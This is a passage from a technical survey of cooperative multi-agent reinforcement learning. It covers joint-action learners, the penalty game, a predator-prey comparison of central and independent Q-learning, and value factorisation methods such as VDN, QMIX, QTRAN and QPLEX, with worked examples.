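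In another experiment, PPO settled on an unstable mix with about 63% stag against an opponent whose strategy was redrawn at random at every step. If that opponent favoured neither animal on average, hare was the better choice, with an average payoff of 2 compared with 0 for stag. The result would then be weak evidence about lost cooperation, and the opponent wasn't learning anyway. *The Price of Paranoia* also argues that hysteretic and lenient learners are good at discovering cooperation but bad at keeping it with a noisy partner. This is plausible, but the paper doesn't test it.

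*Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yamaguchi, 2025) studied much larger teams. Agents on a square grid had to reach a single goal, with a reward of 1 for arriving and a penalty of 0.005 per step. The grid was 8 to 32 cells wide, and agents occupied about 3% to 50% of the cells, which gave 19 conditions with 50 runs each. A run succeeded if every agent reached the goal. Yamaguchi used the variance of the temporal-difference error, the gap between an estimate and its target, as a sign of instability.

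On small, sparse grids, the agents succeeded often and learning was stable. For example, 16 agents on a grid 16 cells wide quickly learned to arrive together. At intermediate sizes and densities, coordination repeatedly formed and broke down, as it did with 18 agents on a grid 24 cells wide. On large or crowded grids, the agents almost never succeeded. Yamaguchi attributes this pattern to drift in each agent's marginal dynamics.

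Part of it has simpler explanations. The smallest team had 2 agents and the largest 288. If each agent independently reached the goal 99% of the time, a team of 2 would succeed in 98% of episodes and a team of 288 in about 6%, even without any drift. An episode also ends once the team's total reward reaches 0.8 per agent, which in a large team can happen before every agent has arrived. The two teams in the example are almost the same size, so the larger grid, where the goal is harder to find, may matter more than the number of partners.

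Yamaguchi also removed the label that identified which agent the shared network was controlling. The three regimes disappeared, and Yamaguchi concludes that small differences between agents cause the drift. But agents with identical policies still change one another's dynamics whenever the shared policy changes. The agents also shared their replay buffer, so their learning was not fully independent.

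*The Coordination Gap* (2026), a smaller study, uses a repeated game where agents do best by taking turns winning. Three independent Q-learners scored 0.146 on a measure of turn-taking, worse than players who acted at random. The split of rewards gave little sign of this failure, since their fairness score was 0.909, compared with 0.969 for random play. According to the paper, the learners fail because an agent that lets another win is repaid only several episodes later, too late for its updates to link the reward to that choice.

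*Quantum Frog* (2026) has two agents cross traffic together. Independent DQN agents succeeded less often than agents trained with MAPPO, a form of PPO whose critic sees the whole team's information. The gap was 32 to 34 percentage points with one or two cars on the road. With one car, however, the best independent run succeeded 79% of the time, against 75% for MAPPO. The best strategy was simply for both agents to rush across at the same time, and independent learners could find it, but not reliably. The critic may account for only part of the gap, because DQN also learns values while MAPPO adjusts a policy in small steps.

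## Learning a value for every joint action

An independent learner's estimate for an action mixes results from everything its partners did at the time. A *joint-action learner* keeps a separate estimate for each combination of actions, so a failed lift with an idle partner doesn't lower its estimate for both robots lifting. *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) compares the two kinds of agent in repeated team games, where the same agents face a single decision repeatedly and share one reward. A joint-action learner must see what every other agent did in each round.

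### One round of learning

A joint-action learner goes through four steps:

1. It observes the joint action $(a_1,\dots,a_n)$ and the reward $r$.
2. It moves its estimate for that joint action towards the reward, and leaves all its other estimates alone:
$$Q(a_1,\dots,a_n) \leftarrow Q(a_1,\dots,a_n) + \alpha\,[\,r - Q(a_1,\dots,a_n)\,]$$
3. For each partner $j$, it adds one to $C_j(a_j)$, its count of how often that partner has chosen that action. Its belief about the partner is the share of past rounds in which the partner chose each action:
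$$\hat\pi_j(a_j) = \frac{C_j(a_j)}{\sum_b C_j(b)}$$
4. It weights the joint values by these beliefs to get an expected value for each of its own actions, which it uses to choose:
$$EV(a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} Q(a_i,a_{-i}) \prod_{j\neq i} \hat\pi_j(a_j)$$

Suppose the first box-lifting robot estimates a value of 0.8 for both robots lifting, −0.4 for either robot lifting alone and 0 for both waiting. Its partner has lifted in 2 of 10 rounds, so lifting has an expected value of −0.16 and waiting −0.08. The robot lifts anyway, to explore, and this time its partner lifts too. With a learning rate of 0.1, the estimate for both lifting rises to 0.82, and the robot's belief that its partner will lift rises from 20% to about 27% (3 of 11 rounds). Lifting now has an expected value of about −0.07 and waiting about −0.11, so the robot prefers to lift, almost entirely because its belief about its partner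 has changed.

Multiplying the beliefs together assumes that the partners choose independently. Claus and Boutilier point out that the choices of agents learning from the same history can become correlated without the agents detecting it, like those of the two helpers who followed the same coin flip.

In a task with several states, the agent keeps a table for each state, and the update also needs a value for the next state, which depends on what the agents will do there. In the earlier task where the robots must carry the box after lifting it, a robot that expects its partner to carry 20% of the time values both lifting at 0.18. If it assumes that the pair will take the best joint action, it values the same lift at 0.9. The values the agents learn now therefore depend on an assumption about how they will choose later. Nash-Q, a method for agents whose interests may conflict, assumes that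 they will play a Nash equilibrium. Wang and Sandholm note in *Reinforcement Learning to Play an Optimal Nash Equilibrium in Team Markov Games* that Nash-Q converges if there is only one equilibrium, but that most games have several.

### A small advantage over independent learners

Claus and Boutilier first compared the two kinds of learner in a game where two agents each choose one of two actions and receive 10 if their actions match and 0 if they don't. Both kinds used Boltzmann exploration, which chooses an action of value $V$ with probability proportional to $e^{V/T}$. The temperature $T$ starts high, making choices nearly random, and falls over time, so the agent increasingly picks the action with the highest value.

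Over 100 trials, independent learners coordinated quickly. Joint-action learners were only slightly more likely to match after the same number of rounds, a disappointing gain given that they see everything their partner does.

The reason is that step 4 averages the joint values over beliefs about the partner, which discards most of what the joint table adds. Suppose the partner chooses left in 60% of rounds and right in the rest. A joint-action learner has a learned value of 10 for matching, weights it by its beliefs, and values left at 6 and right at 4. An independent learner has no model of the partner, but its average reward is also about 6 for left and 4 for right.

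Joint-action learners and independent learners differ in how fast they respond to a change. When a joint-action learner observes its partner choosing left, it raises its value for left and lowers its value for right, whichever action it took itself. An independent learner can revise only its estimate for the action it took. Claus and Boutilier attribute the joint-action learners' small lead to the larger gaps between their action values, which make Boltzmann exploration slightly more likely to choose the better action.

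### The penalty game

The averaging step does more harm in another of their games, the *penalty game*. Both agents receive the payoff listed for their pair of actions, and $k$ is zero or negative.

| | A: left | A: middle | A: right |
|---|---|---|---|
| B: left | 10 | 0 | $k$ |
| B: middle | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| B: right | $k$ | 0 | 10 |

The agents do best when both choose left or both choose right, but they incur the penalty if one chooses left and the other chooses right. If B chooses at random, left and right each earn A an average of $(10+k)/3$, while middle earns 2/3, so middle is the better choice when $k$ is below −8.

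A larger penalty makes A less willing to leave middle. Suppose A believes that B chooses middle a third of the time. If $k$ is −10, A prefers left once it thinks B chooses left more than about 37% of the time and right less than 30%. Chance can easily produce such an imbalance in the first few rounds. If $k$ is −100, A prefers left only if it thinks B chooses left more than 61% of the time and right less than 6%. Consistent with this, Claus and Boutilier ran 100 trials at each penalty and found that joint-action learners ended up on one of the best pairs less often as the penalty grew. They report the same general pattern for independent learners.

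They also argue that both kinds of learner will almost surely settle on some Nash equilibrium if exploration and learning rates decrease in the right way. But both agents choosing middle is also an equilibrium, since neither gains by switching alone. By the time they settle there, each may have accurate values for all nine pairs, including the two whose rewards are five times as high. In the climbing game, joint-action learners likewise settle for 7, even though their tables include the 11.

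Beliefs based on old rounds make it even harder to leave, as they did for the box robot that counted all its past rounds. Claus and Boutilier mention that basing beliefs only on recent rounds helped in their early experiments.

### More optimistic ways to choose

So the agents know enough about the game here, but they need a better way to use that knowledge. Claus and Boutilier tried three, all of which keep the joint table and Boltzmann exploration but score the actions differently.

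- The *optimistic* rule scores each action by its best joint value, as if the partner were sure to choose the matching action.
- The *weighted optimistic* rule multiplies that best value by the believed probability that the partner will choose the matching action.
- The *combined* rule averages the best value and the ordinary expected value. The weights are adjustable, and the experiment used equal ones.

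Suppose that $k$ is −10 and A believes that B chooses left 35% of the time, middle 35% and right 30%. A's scores are then:

| Rule | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary expected value | 0.5 | 0.7 | −0.5 |
| Optimistic | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| Weighted optimistic | 3.5 | 0.7 | 3.0 |
| Combined | 5.25 | 1.35 | 4.75 |

Under the ordinary rule, A favours middle. Under the optimistic rule, A rejects middle but values left and right equally. If both agents choose between left and right at random, they earn an average of $(10-10)/2 = 0$, less than the 2 they could get from middle. Under the weighted and combined rules, A leans towards left because B does, and this preference grows if B reasons the same way about A.

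The results at $k = -10$ were as expected. Agents using the ordinary rule sometimes reached a best pair and sometimes settled on middle. Purely optimistic agents did badly. Agents using the weighted optimistic rule or the combined rule reached a best pair every time, and those using the combined rule also earned more while learning. Claus and Boutilier call these experiments preliminary and draw few formal conclusions from them.

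Optimism is safer with a joint table than it was for the independent learners in the previous section, which could attribute a high reward to their partner's action when it was due to chance. A joint-action learner can average the rewards for each pair of actions and be optimistic only about which action its partner will choose. However, it must try each pair enough times for the average to be reliable.

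### What it costs to reach the best pair

*Coordination in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Chalkiadakis and Boutilier, 2003) retested these rules with heavier penalties and random rewards that averaged the listed payoffs. At $k = -20$, the optimistic and combined rules both reached a best pair in nearly all of 30 runs. The optimistic rule may have done better than before because both agents see the same joint actions and rewards, so chance differences between the estimated values of left and right can lead both agents to break the tie the same way. At $k = -100$, with more variable rewards, the combined rule reached a best pair in every run, but the optimistic rule never settled.

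Agents that could not use their partner's actions did just as well in some of these tests. WoLF-PHC, the independent learner that never found the best pair in the climbing game, reached a best pair in every run at both penalties, and at $k = -20$ it also collected more reward than the optimistic and combined rules. FMQ, the forerunner of recursive FMQ, reached one in nearly every run at −20 but not at −100. *Reinforcement Learning of Coordination in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems*, by FMQ's inventors, Kapetanakis and Kudenko (2002), had reported that independent learners with the right rule for choosing actions converge almost always on the best joint action, even when failures to coordinate are heavily penalized. The penalty game therefore doesn't show that agents need joint values to find the best pair, since a good choice rule can be enough.

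Chalkiadakis and Boutilier object to judging these methods only by their final behavior. With a discount factor of 0.95, choosing middle forever is worth 40, and matching on left forever is worth 200. At $k = -20$, a pair could suffer six penalties in a row before matching on left and still total slightly more than 40. At $k = -100$, the total after just two penalties in a row is about −15. Their agents keep probabilities over possible games and partner strategies, and explore only if what they might learn seems worth the likely penalties. At $k = -20$, one version reached a best pair in 25 of 30 runs and received far more reward than the optimistic and combined rules. At $k = -100$, agents with good initial information about the rewards mostly settled for middle, which is sensible when penalties are that large.

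Wang and Sandholm showed what learning joint values can guarantee if losses during learning don't matter. They separate two problems, identifying the game and learning to play it. Their agents estimate the joint values and then replace them with a virtual game, in which every joint action whose value is within a small margin of the best has a reward of 1 and all others have a reward of 0. In the penalty game, matching on left or right gives 1, and the virtual game removes both the penalty and the incentive to choose middle. Each agent responds to a random sample of recent joint actions and picks at random among equally good responses. If two agents are stuck on middle, all their actions look equally good, so they choose at random until they reach a rewarded pair. A further rule then makes them repeat it.

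The margin has to shrink more slowly than the errors in the estimated values, or the agents might discard a best pair because of a bad estimate. Wang and Sandholm proved that if this condition holds and exploration decreases but never stops, the agents reach an optimal equilibrium with probability 1 in any team Markov game with finitely many states and actions. Their algorithm was the first with this guarantee. The proof relies on the agents continuing to try every joint action in every state, which is easy with one state and nine pairs of actions.

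### Predators that learn joint values

*Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate* (Atif, Atif and colleagues, 2026) tests how much this requirement matters in a task with many steps. It is a revised version of the tabular chase comparison from the previous section. Two predators hunt two prey on a grid of 5 × 5 or 8 × 8 cells with a few obstacles. All four agents choose at the same time to move in one of four directions or stay put, and a predator captures a prey by ending a step in its cell. An episode ends after two captures or 200 steps.

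There are six settings, which combine three speed conditions (predators faster, prey faster, or both equal) with two stamina conditions (unlimited, or reduced by movement). Predators earn 100 for a capture and lose 5 per step, and captured prey lose 100. Agents also receive small extra rewards, called *shaping* rewards, which predators get for moving closer to the prey and prey get for moving further from the predators.

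The study compares four versions of Q-learning, which differ in what the agents learn and how they use it.

| Method | What the agents learn | How they choose |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | Each agent learns values for its own 5 actions from its own reward | Each takes its own best action |
| Independent with team reward | The same, from the team's summed reward | Each takes its own best action |
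| Central | The team learns one table of 25 joint actions from its summed reward | Each averages the table over its partner's 5 actions and takes its best |
| Central with joint execution | The same table | Both take their part of the best joint action |

The central learners resemble Claus and Boutilier's joint-action learners, except that they give all the partner's actions equal weight and never revise those weights. In the penalty game with $k = -10$, an agent that chose this way would keep choosing middle even if its partner picked left every time.

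Atif and colleagues tested all four combinations of independent and central learners as predators and prey, running each condition for 200,000 episodes with 10 random seeds. They measured capture time, the average number of steps per episode at the end of training. To measure coordination directly, they wrote down their predictions and then replayed the trained agents with learning switched off. They counted predators as coordinated only if the pair passed two tests. The pair had to capture more together than each member's results with a random partner would suggest, and they had to catch prey together, or approach from opposite sides, more often than random predators did.

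Central learning made agents worse in both roles on both grids. Central predators took up to 18.2 more steps to catch prey than independent ones, and central prey survived up to 24.4 fewer steps. The differences were statistically significant in 22 of 24 comparisons on the small grid and in all 24 on the large one. The agents had still learned something, because trained agents beat random ones in every setting and with every seed.

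Central teams did worse partly because they shared a reward. On the small grid at equal speed, episodes between two central teams lasted 7.6 steps longer than episodes between two independent ones. The shared reward accounted for 3.3 of those steps and the joint table for 4.3. The central learners weren't simply slow to catch up, since training five times as long roughly doubled the gap between the two methods on the small grid, although this result comes from only three seeds. Without shaping rewards, the gap at equal speed shrank to at most 1.4 steps on either grid, so its size depends heavily on the reward design.

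Joint values also did not produce more teamwork. On the small grid, trained predators often ended up at the same prey, but they tended to come from the same side, as they would if each just chased the nearest prey. Central predators caught prey together less often than independent ones in all 12 comparisons. The only cases that passed both tests involved independent predators, and even these no longer passed when the agents stopped making random moves. No team coordinated on the large grid.

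### Acting on the best joint action

Joint execution changed the result in one setting, the small grid with faster prey and unlimited stamina. Central predators that averaged over each other's actions needed 40.8 steps there, while those that took the best joint action needed 23.7, a 42% reduction that held in all 10 seeds. Both learned the same kind of table with the same update, so the gain came from how the predators used the table, including how they explored. The joint-action pair also captured more together than its members' separate results would suggest and flanked its prey more often. But a later check showed that the two caught prey together no more often than random predators did, so Atif and colleagues don't count this as full coordination.

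In the other small-grid settings, the predators gained little or nothing from joint execution. When they were faster than the prey but had limited stamina, captures took 5.7 steps longer with joint execution. On the large grid, joint-execution predators were 6% to 15% slower to capture the prey than ordinary central ones in every setting and every seed.

The likely explanation is *coverage*, the share of states and joint actions that the agents have actually tried.

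| | 5 × 5 grid | 8 × 8 grid |
|---|---|---|
| Possible states | about 280,000 | about 11.3 million |
| Share of states visited | 92–99% | 40–58% |
| Visits in which the top-rated action was untried: | | |
| independent predators | 2–7% | 51–82% |
| central predators | 7–27% | 87–94% |
| joint-execution predators | 14–27% | 80–94% |

An untried action can rank highest because all values start at zero and most rewards are negative. If the team has only ever lost 10 points per step with a joint action, 5 for each predator, the value of that action drops below zero and every untried one ranks above it. On the large grid, agents reached most of the states they visited only once or twice. After two visits to a state, an independent learner has tried at most two of its five actions, and a team at most two of its 25 joint actions. So when joint-execution predators on that grid took their highest-valued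 joint action, it was nearly always one they hadn't yet tried in that state.

Atif and colleagues call this explanation plausible but did not test it directly. They didn't lower the starting values, which would stop untried actions from looking attractive, or train for longer on the large grid. Part of the joint-execution predators' slowdown on the large grid also came from exploring as a team, since they did somewhat better against faster prey with random moves switched off.

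### A tie-breaking rule that decided the winner

Leaving many actions untried also makes comparisons between methods unreliable. Untried actions all have the value zero, so the program needs a rule for breaking ties. In the usual implementation, independent learners take the first action in the list, a move to the right, while central learners choose at random. Atif and colleagues used random choice for both in their main comparison, but also ran the usual version. The table shows how many more steps an episode lasted on the large grid when both sides used central rather than independent learning.

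| Setting | Usual tie rules | Random ties for both |
|---|---|---|
| Equal speed | +5.5 | −5.6 |
| Equal speed, limited stamina | +6.4 | −10.9 |
| Faster predators | +8.4 | +0.4 |
| Faster predators, limited stamina | +6.2 | −5.8 |
| Faster prey | +0.2 | −6.2 |
| Faster prey, limited stamina | +13.4 | −4.6 |

Independent teams finish sooner in five of six settings with the usual rules, but central teams finish sooner in five with matching rules. On the small grid, where agents had tried most of the actions they rated highly, the tie rule changed capture times by at most 2 steps.

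The shorter central episodes in the right-hand column could be due to worse prey rather than better predators, since both sides used the same method in these runs. On the large grid, central learning hurt the prey more than the predators in five of six settings. This difference can't be seen without also matching different methods against each other.

The rule can also make predators look like a team, although these predators were no better as a pair than on their own. Predators that both drift right when in doubt make related moves, and a statistical measure of how much one predator's move reveals about the other's rose in all 12 comparisons.

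### When the task requires joint action

The most important limit of the predator study is that one predator can capture a prey alone. Teamwork could help but was not required, so the central learners had little to gain from their larger table. Atif and colleagues wrote a version that needs two predators per capture but did not run it. The central learners also had the least informed beliefs possible, and beliefs that tracked the partner might have done better.

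Learning joint values can help when success depends on a precise combination of actions. *Is an Exponentially Growing Action Space Really That Bad?* (De Kock, Pretorius and Shock, 2025) introduces a game like the climbing game for any number of agents. Fully centralised learning found the best joint action while decentralised learning failed, and the paper reports similar trends on more modern benchmarks. Atif and colleagues add that the centralised controller in that study did better when it had ample experience but lost its advantage in larger settings, which matches the difference between their own two grids.

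A neural network still needs data covering the joint actions, just as a table does. *Analysing Factorizations of Action-Value Networks for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) tested a network that learns joint values on a larger game similar to the climbing game, where one action gives a high reward only if every agent chooses it. The network failed to learn the correct values in the time allowed because there were too many joint actions. *Optimistic ε-Greedy Exploration for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that agents that rarely sample the best joint actions systematically underestimate their values, which makes the agents even less likely to try them again.

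Networks can also overestimate the value of an untried joint action. A table leaves that value where it started, but a network extrapolates from the combinations it has seen, and an update that takes the highest value in the next state can pick a guess that is far too high. In *Revisiting Cooperative Off-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Xie and Lu identify extrapolation as the main cause of wrong targets in methods that learn joint values from stored experience, and find that the errors get worse as the number of agents grows.

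## Building the team's value from individual values

Eight agents with ten actions each have 100 million joint actions, far too many to list or try. Even with a complete table, each agent would have to choose its action alone. *Value factorisation* deals with both problems by building the team's value from individual values, one set for each agent. Each agent picks the action with the highest of its own ten values, so the team makes about 80 comparisons instead of 100 million.

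This only works if the agents' individual best actions together form the best joint action. Son, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *QTRAN*, call this condition *Individual-Global-Max* (IGM). Write $h_i$ for agent $i$'s history of observations and actions, $Q_i$ for its individual values and $Q_{tot}$ for the team's value:

$$\arg\max_{a_1,\dots,a_n} Q_{tot}(h,a_1,\dots,a_n) = \big(\arg\max_{a_1} Q_1(h_1,a_1),\;\dots,\;\arg\max_{a_n} Q_n(h_n,a_n)\big)$$

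The condition only concerns the learned $Q_{tot}$. If $Q_{tot}$ is highest for the wrong joint action, the agents can satisfy the condition and still choose badly.

### VDN: a sum of individual values

The simplest way to satisfy the condition is to add the individual values up, as Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017) did in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (VDN):

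$$Q_{tot}(h,a_1,\dots,a_n) = \sum_{i=1}^n Q_i(h_i,a_i)$$

Each training update has four steps:

1. Each agent's network takes in that agent's history and outputs a value for each of its actions.
2. The algorithm adds up the values of the actions that the agents took.
3. It computes a target from the team's reward and the best individual values at the next step, $y = r + \gamma \sum_i \max_{b} Q_i(h'_i,b)$.
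4. It adjusts all the networks together to reduce $(y - Q_{tot})^2$.

Suppose two agents value their actions at 0.3 and 0.2, the team receives a reward of 1, and the episode ends. The values sum to 0.5, which is 0.5 too low, so with a learning rate of 0.1 both values rise by 0.05. An independent learner with a value of 0.3 would have an error of 0.7, because its value alone is compared with the whole reward.

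Sunehag and colleagues tested VDN on seven two-player tasks with ten runs each, and it clearly beat both independent learners and a centralised learner. In one task, agents fetched and returned objects for a shared reward. Each agent learned values that rose before its own deliveries, although the reward didn't indicate which agent had earned it. The centralised learner often produced a "lazy agent", which did little because its exploration disturbed a teammate that had already learned something useful. VDN had the same problem in a version of the fetching task with a single narrow corridor, unless the agents shared network weights.

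A sum can't represent every team value, even when agents have no trouble agreeing. *QMIX* (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2018) gives a two-step example. The first agent picks one of two games, and then both agents choose A or B. The reward in the first game is always 7. In the second, it is 8 if both choose B, 1 if only one does and 0 if neither does. If the agents try all pairs equally often, the sum that best fits the second game assigns 6.5 to the pair worth 8. VDN therefore picks the first game and gets 7.

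### QMIX: a monotonic mixing network

QMIX replaces the sum with a function $f_s$ that may be curved and may differ from state to state, provided that raising an individual value never lowers the team's value:

$$Q_{tot} = f_s(Q_1,\dots,Q_n), \qquad \frac{\partial f_s}{\partial Q_i} \ge 0 \text{ for every agent } i$$

This is enough for IGM because, as *Fixing Incomplete Value Function Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains, if $f_s$ never decreases in any of its inputs, it reaches its maximum when every input is at its own maximum.

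The function is a small neural network, the *mixing network*. If $q$ is the list of individual values and $\varphi$ a fixed increasing curve, it computes

$$Q_{tot} = w_2(s)^\top \varphi\big(W_1(s)\,q + b_1(s)\big) + b_2(s), \qquad W_1(s),\,w_2(s) \ge 0.$$

Other networks, called hypernetworks, take in the state and output the weights $W_1$ and $w_2$ and the biases $b_1$ and $b_2$. Taking absolute values keeps the weights non-negative, but the biases can have either sign. Hypernetworks let the state affect the team's value in any way. If the state were instead an input to the mixing network, like the individual values, it could only affect the team's value monotonically.

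Training follows the same four steps as VDN, with $f_s$ in place of the sum. The target comes from an older copy of the networks, which the algorithm refreshes periodically so that the target doesn't change with every update. After training, the agents keep their own networks and no longer need the mixing network or the state. In the two-step game, QMIX learns the correct value of 8 and chooses the second game.

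In the original experiments on combat tasks in the video game StarCraft II, both additions mattered when a team had several types of unit. Without the state, QMIX did about as well as VDN or slightly better. More recently, *Agent Q-Mix* (2026) applied the same kind of mixing network to teams of language-model agents.

QMIX can't represent a value in which an agent's ranking of its own actions depends on what the others do at the same moment. *PairVDN* (2025) gives the example of cars at a crossroads, each of which can stop or go. Going is better than stopping if the other car stops and much worse if it goes. A monotonic function has to rank "go" either above or below "stop" in both cases.

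### A payoff matrix that defeats both

Son and colleagues introduced a small game that has become the standard test of this limit. Two agents each choose A, B or C, and both receive the payoff for their pair of choices.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 8 | −12 | −12 |
| **B** | −12 | 0 | 0 |
| **C** | −12 | 0 | 0 |

If the agents choose at random, A earns an average of −5.33, B and C each earn −4, and the overall average is −4.44. The best-fitting sum gives each pair its row average plus its column average minus the overall average. For both agents choosing A, that is −5.33 − 5.33 + 4.44 = −6.22.

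| Pair | True payoff | Best-fitting sum | Trained QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose A | 8 | −6.22 | about −8 |
| Only one chooses A | −12 | −4.89 | about −8 |
| Neither chooses A | 0 | −3.56 | about 0 |

The sum gives the best pair of actions the lowest value, so the team ends up with 0. This happens because the sum ranks each action by its average payoff over the partner's random choices, a problem called relative overgeneralisation that also affects independent learners. A would rank highest only if each agent chose it more than 37.5% of the time, and random choice gives only 33.3%.

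The monotonic fit fails for a different reason. If A ranks first for both agents, a pair with one A must have at least as high a value as a pair with none, although their true payoffs are −12 and 0 respectively. The best compromise assigns −6 to all eight of those pairs and the correct 8 to the pair with two As. If A ranks last, the best pair can't have a higher value than the four pairs worth −12. The best compromise for those five pairs is −8, which is the value Son and colleagues' trained QMIX learned.

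The ranking with A first fits slightly better, with a total squared error of 288 against 320. QMIX probably misses it because training moves in small steps. A's poor average pushes its values down early on, and the mixing network then fits the payoffs around that lower ranking. *Weighted QMIX* (Rashid, Farquhar and colleagues, 2020) presents the matrix as a case where even an exact monotonic fit picks the wrong pair, but the fit it shows has an error of 400, so it isn't the best one.

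Their point does hold for a harder version in *QPLEX* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2020), where the reward is 6 instead of 0 when both agents choose B or both choose C. Ranking A first now gives an error of 486, while a fit that ranks B first and A last gives only 344. A perfectly trained QMIX would therefore choose a pair of actions with a reward of 6 instead of the pair with a reward of 8.

### More weight on good joint actions

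These errors count all nine pairs equally, although the team will use only the best one. Weighted QMIX keeps the monotonic function but multiplies the error for each joint action by a weight. In its ideal form, the best joint action has weight 1 and all others have a smaller weight $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.1$ in the harder matrix, the error for putting A first falls from 486 to about 49. The error for putting A last falls only to about 117, because the error on the 8 still has weight 1. Rashid and colleagues proved that a small enough $\alpha$ always gives the best joint action the highest team value.

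The best joint action isn't known in advance, so the practical algorithm trains a second network to estimate joint values without the monotonic restriction. One version gives full weight to the current choice and to joint actions that this network estimates to be better. Another gives full weight to joint actions that the mixing network underestimates. The drawback is that the extra network must learn joint values from samples, which brings coverage problems.

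Weighted QMIX solved a predator-prey task that QMIX could not. But Wang and colleagues found that the two performed about equally well overall on 17 StarCraft II tasks. Fourteen of these came from the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), a set of cooperative combat tasks in which each agent controls one unit, and three were new.

Tao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, constructed a payoff matrix where agents that have found the best pair of actions leave it again, whatever $\alpha$ is. This seems compatible with the guarantee because other joint actions can tie with the best one for the highest team value, and the agents may then pick one of those.

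### QTRAN and QPLEX

QTRAN also trains an unrestricted joint value, $Q_{jt}$, but asks less of the individual values. If $\bar a$ is the joint action made up of the agents' individual best actions, it requires

$$\sum_i Q_i(h_i,a_i) + V(h) - Q_{jt}(h,a) \;\begin{cases} = 0 & \text{if } a = \bar a \\ \ge 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $V$ corrects for what the agents can't see. The sum only has to be right for the joint action that the agents choose, and may be far too high elsewhere. In Son and colleagues' matrix, the trained sum was 8.00 for both agents choosing A and about 6.1 when the first agent chose A alone, which really pays −12. This does no harm, because 6.1 is still less than 8.

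QTRAN can in principle handle any task where individual values satisfying IGM exist. But it enforces its two requirements through penalties in the training loss, so the networks can violate them during training. Son and colleagues tested it on a chase where a team earned 1 if at least two predators caught a prey together and lost up to 1.5 if one caught it alone. With four predators and the higher penalties, VDN and QMIX predators learned to run away from the prey. A stricter variant of QTRAN learned to hunt, but the basic version never earned a positive reward at the highest penalty. QTRAN later came last in Wang and colleagues' StarCraft comparison, and they suspect its soft penalties were the cause.

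QPLEX builds the condition into the network instead. It splits each agent's values into the best value, $V_i = \max_b Q_i(h_i,b)$, and the *advantage* $A_i = Q_i - V_i$, which is zero for the best action and negative for any worse one. Leaving out a step that adjusts both using the state, the team's value is

$$Q_{tot} = \sum_i V_i + \sum_i \lambda_i(h,a)\,A_i, \qquad \lambda_i(h,a) > 0.$$

If every agent takes its best action, the second sum is zero. Any worse action makes it negative, so IGM always holds. The weights $\lambda_i$ depend on the whole joint action, so the network can lower the value of each combination by a different amount. To reproduce the original matrix, let both agents have $V_i = 4$, with an advantage of 0 for A and −1 for B and C. If only one agent chooses A, a weight of 20 on the other agent's advantage gives 8 − 20 = −12. If neither chooses A, weights of 4 give 8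 − 4 − 4 = 0.

Wang and colleagues proved that QPLEX can represent every joint value that satisfies IGM. When they trained the methods on the harder matrix with uniformly sampled pairs, QPLEX, QTRAN and weighted QMIX all found the pair with reward 8, while VDN and QMIX did not. QPLEX's weights come from an attention module, a network component that learns how much each input matters. A larger module learned the matrix faster, but they used a small one for StarCraft because complex networks are harder to train there.

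A method that can represent the right answer may still fail to reach it in training. Suppose that in the harder matrix, both QPLEX agents rank B first. The pair of Bs must then have the highest team value, so the best fit gives 7 to both that pair (truly 6) and the pair of As (truly 8). All other values can be exact, so the total squared error is only 2. If one agent switches to ranking A first, the highest value must go to a pair worth −12, and the error rises to 264. It falls to 0 only when the other agent switches too. Tao and colleagues call a joint action where training can settle a *stable point*, and show that QPLEX can have several wrong ones.

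### Payoffs for pairs of agents

A *coordination graph* adds terms that depend on two agents' actions at once:

$$Q_{tot} = \sum_i f_i(a_i) + \sum_{(i,j)} f_{ij}(a_i,a_j)$$

The second sum runs over the pairs that the graph connects. With two agents, a single pair term is a complete joint table, so it can represent both matrices and the crossroads. If eight agents have five actions each and every pair is connected, there are 28 pairs and 700 pair values, compared with 390,625 joint actions.

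The drawback is that an agent's best action again depends on what its neighbours choose, so the agents must exchange messages before they act, or a central program must choose for them. *PairVDN*, which also uses pairwise values, needs a special algorithm to find the best joint action.

*Deep Coordination Graphs* (2019) tested the idea on a task where eight agents hunt eight prey and incur a penalty of 2 when an agent tries to catch a prey alone. VDN, QMIX and independent Q-learners all ended with a return of 0, while agents with a graph connecting every pair did best. These agents kept finding the reward for a joint catch, whereas the others stopped trying to catch anything.

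Pairwise terms can't always represent the team's value. *Non-Linear Coordination Graphs* (2022) uses a game where the reward depends on how many of four agents choose B, and proves that pairwise terms can't represent it. Suppose, for instance, that the team earns 1 only if all four choose B. When only the number of Bs matters, pairwise terms add up to a quadratic function of that number. A quadratic that is 0 for zero, one, two and three Bs must also be 0 for four. Terms for three or four agents would fix this, but they need more data.

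### When training finds the best joint action

In *Beyond Monotonicity*, Hu, Cui and colleagues (2025) studied how exploration affects these results after removing QMIX's restriction on the weights. Without the restriction, the mixing network can fit any payoff matrix, but its design doesn't ensure that the agents' individual choices form the best joint action. This version and QMIX both failed when the agents explored uniformly at random. When the agents mostly took the actions they currently rated best and explored occasionally, the unrestricted version learned the correct payoffs and chose the best pair of actions in two matrices, one of which was Son and colleagues' matrix with 12 in place of 8.

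Hu and colleagues argue that near-greedy exploration makes wrong solutions unstable because an agent can always improve the payoff by changing its action. Their proof assumes that one agent can do this alone. But in their first matrix, if one agent switches to A from a pair of actions worth 0 and the other doesn't, the payoff falls to −12. The proof therefore doesn't guarantee that training will find the best pair, although the experiment shows that it can.

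The unrestricted version also beat QMIX, QPLEX and QTRAN on three StarCraft maps and three football tasks, with five runs each. But it also used a different training target and extra rewards for visiting unfamiliar states, so removing the restriction may explain only part of the gain. More exploration helped the unrestricted version but not QMIX, which suggests that QMIX's main problem here was the limited range of team value functions it could represent.

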